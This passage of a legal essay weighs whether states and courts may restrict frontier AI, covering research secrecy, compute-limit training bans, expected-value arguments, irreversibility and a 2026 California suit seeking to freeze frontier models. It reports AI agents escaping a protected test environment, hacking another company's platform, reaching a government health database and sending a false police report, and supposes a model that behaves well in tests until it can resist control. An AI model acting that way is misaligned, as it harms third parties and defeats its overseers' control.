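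A legislature might go further and restrict the research that makes such models possible. Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials could classify discoveries about AI and punish anyone who published them. They consider this a classic prior restraint. They doubt the government could show the immediate damage courts require, because AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power as the atomic bomb had.

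Since that assessment in September 2025, AI agents have escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, but those incidents involved finished systems. A paper on a more efficient training method would still do no damage until someone spent months building a model with it, so Mark and Scher's conclusion still holds. German law leads to a similar result, because it protects research strongly and because scientists also learn from published findings how to make models safer.

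The milder alternative is voluntary secrecy, which has worked before. From 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would be excellent for slowing neutrons, which helps sustain a reactor's chain reaction. German scientists got similar measurements wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But the physicists who kept these secrets knew each other and feared the same enemy, while AI researchers work for rival companies in several countries. A government could still require secrecy from researchers it pays. A general power to classify AI research would probably fail on both continents, but a narrow ban on publishing working instructions for an attack would have a better chance.

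### The training ban

A law could forbid any training run above 10^27 operations. The imagined model already exists, so this ban would stop its successor. The ban is suitable if more computing power usually produces more dangerous models, although better methods would gradually let developers build such models below the limit.

At the necessity step, much depends on which danger the legislature has in mind. If it is worried about attackers, an obvious alternative is to let the developer train the larger model in a secure facility, test it at set intervals and release it only if it passes. A model kept there doesn't help attackers unless they steal it. If the legislature is worried that the model itself might escape, this alternative is much weaker, because the testing would create the danger. The 2026 escapes give this argument some factual support, but they don't come close to showing that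 a larger model would cause a catastrophe. A developer would also answer that the state should require better containment first.

The burden is also the heaviest of the four, because the ban would stop research and delay useful products even if every test so far had gone well. When the German court upheld the duties on growers, it stressed that they did not amount to a ban. France's Conseil constitutionnel was more permissive and upheld the permanent ban on hydraulic fracturing, but geologists could describe that method and its effects in detail. In most European courts, a permanent ban would probably fail on today's evidence. A moratorium of a year or two, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence, has perhaps an even chance of being upheld.

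In the United States, the ban may be easier to defend than a permit, because how strictly courts review a law depends heavily on whether it regulates speech. A compute limit applies whether a model writes poetry or designs drugs, and officials can enforce it without reading the model's output. A court might therefore treat it as economic regulation or apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

Mark and Scher warn that moratoriums come close to classic prior restraints if the First Amendment protects AI. The best support for their warning is a 1983 ruling against Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Although ink is not speech, the tax singled out the press. A limit only on the computing power used for language models might look similar. The government could reply that it had singled out a hazard, and that developers could still publish whatever they liked with smaller models.

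Developers could also claim that the ban takes their property without compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A temporary limit that Congress enacted on a substantial record would therefore be at least as likely to survive as a permit requirement. A permanent limit would be harder to defend, because a court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask whether secure training and testing could protect the public with much less effect on speech.

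### Why judges do not just multiply

Supporters of a ban may object that these forecasts pay too little attention to the size of the possible disaster. Suppose someone guesses that the next model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths:

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

No state would tolerate a product certain to kill 1,000 people. If courts compared only expected deaths, they would treat a guessed risk with the same expected deaths just as seriously, and the guess would justify almost any restriction, including searching every user's conversations.

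But nobody can show that the chance is one in a million. If it is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is one, and if it is one in a thousand, the number is a million. Someone else might guess that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a plague that would kill a billion people. Then a ban would also result in 1,000 expected deaths, and the same method would both require the ban and forbid it. Anyone losing the argument could raise the stakes by counting all the people who might be born in the future. Philosophers call this kind of argument, in which a large enough imagined outcome can outweigh any doubt about it, Pascal's mugging.

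Some forecasts can be checked. Suppose, again with invented figures, that intelligence services estimate a 10 per cent chance each year that some group will seriously try to make a pathogen, and a 20 per cent chance that the group would use this model. Suppose also that laboratory trials suggest the model would raise the group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The model then adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to the yearly probability of a successful attack, or 400 expected deaths a year.

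That is fewer than the 1,000 from the guess, but it makes a much stronger legal case because the developer can dispute each number, new evidence can change it, and a judge can see which safeguard would reduce it. Courts require some evidence of this kind before they accept a lower probability for a greater harm.

American judges once came close to multiplying the gravity of a harm by its probability. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. The leading opinion weighed the restriction on speech against the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". Because an overthrow would be extremely grave, the Court did not need to find that it was likely or near. The Court largely abandoned this approach for advocacy when it adopted the imminence requirement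 in *Brandenburg*. The history supports the critics of multiplication, because fear of an enormous harm led the Court to allow the imprisonment of people whose party had little prospect of success.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The courts' approach depends on legislators being able to start with an imperfect rule, watch what happens and improve it. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator after a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and reformed banking after the financial crisis. This works only if enough people survive to improve the law. If a disaster could be permanent, better evidence may come too late to be useful.

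This matters even without an extreme outcome. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that delaying it for a year would cost 10 million euros but would reveal whether it is. If the state can recall the model after 30 million euros of damage, releasing it now has an expected cost of 3 million, so waiting is a mistake. If nobody can recall it and the damage would reach 500 million, the expected cost of release is 50 million, so the state should wait even though the model is no more likely to be dangerous.

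This is a good argument for delaying the release of weights, but it still needs evidence, because the conclusion depends on the chance being 10 per cent. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected cost of an irreversible release would be only 50,000 euros, far less than the cost of waiting.

Restrictions can also have permanent effects. Patients may die while a useful drug is delayed, and a government may never dismantle a system it built to monitor every data centre. If irreversibility alone lowered the standard of proof, it would do so for opponents of a ban too. Judges already consider irreversibility in a more limited way. The German court cited the difficulty of recalling modified organisms as a reason to give parliament more freedom, but the woman who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth still had to explain how it could do so.

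Irreversibility should therefore affect mainly when a restriction starts and how long it lasts. It can justify acting on early test results and making the developer bear the cost of a delay. This approach still doesn't cover a disaster that gives no warning, such as when a model behaves well in every test until it is powerful enough to resist control. The courts answer that a free society accepts some residual risk. That is easier to accept for a reactor accident than for human extinction, and no court has yet had to apply this principle to a serious, well-supported claim about extinction.

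### Whether the state must act

So far the question has been whether a state may restrict a model. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about this risk and that most experts who warn of it do not consider it highly probable.

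They combine two rules. The first is the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone protective measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay might have irreversible consequences. They consider this a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. The second is states' duty under human rights treaties to protect life, including from private parties. They conclude that these rules together require states to act against a possible threat to everyone's life before scientists can say how probable it is.

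The second rule has firm support. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish dump in Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years before the explosion. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whoever carries them out. In 2025 the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about climate change, advising that states must take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the environment, including by regulating companies.

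The precautionary principle is a weaker foundation. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate its content, and it may permit action without requiring it. The Turkish authorities also knew about a specific dump and a specific gas, whereas nobody has described a route to extinction by AI in comparable detail.

Any such duty would also leave states a wide choice of means, so a government with a reasonable disclosure or testing law could probably claim to have complied. Druzin and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act does not directly address extinction, but the Code of Practice that followed now calls for developers to examine the loss of control over a model. Their case is strongest against a country that does nothing. In the United States, the Constitution is unlikely to support such a duty, since the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it generally does not require the state to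 protect people from private violence.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit organisations asked a California court to impose limits on AI capabilities that legislators had not imposed. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to bar these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting research into more capable AI.

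California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They probably make this claim because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverting resources can be enough to let an organisation sue.

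Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful in their complaint. These range from deploying systems that hack other people's computers to developing AI that improves itself. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for activities that endanger or obstruct the community, such as polluting a river.

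Their evidence is strongest on hacking. The complaint describes how hundreds of agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform, which OpenAI did not notice for days. It adds that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. Judges can deal with this kind of harm, and an order to contain the agents would address it directly.

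The complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders as evidence of the larger danger. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. That figure is alarming, but a judge cannot tell from it what would happen, how, or which company's model would cause it, and so cannot weigh it like a test result.

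Courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine because serious harm was highly probable, although nobody had shown that the site was leaking. The non-profits would have to show a similar probability of harm from models that do not exist yet. The court would also have to decide how to measure whether a new model is "more capable", and California judges may decline such cases when the remedy would require them to set complex economic policy. California has so far chosen disclosure. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for the freeze much more difficult, and the comparison with Illinois supports that view. The court is unlikely to grant the freeze but could issue a narrower order about escaping agents.

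Several states have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked for a temporary order against building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Florida's request resembles a permit with an outside examiner, which a judge could supervise more easily than a freeze. The eight states' condition may amount to a ban, since nobody yet knows how to ensure alignment.

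After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November.
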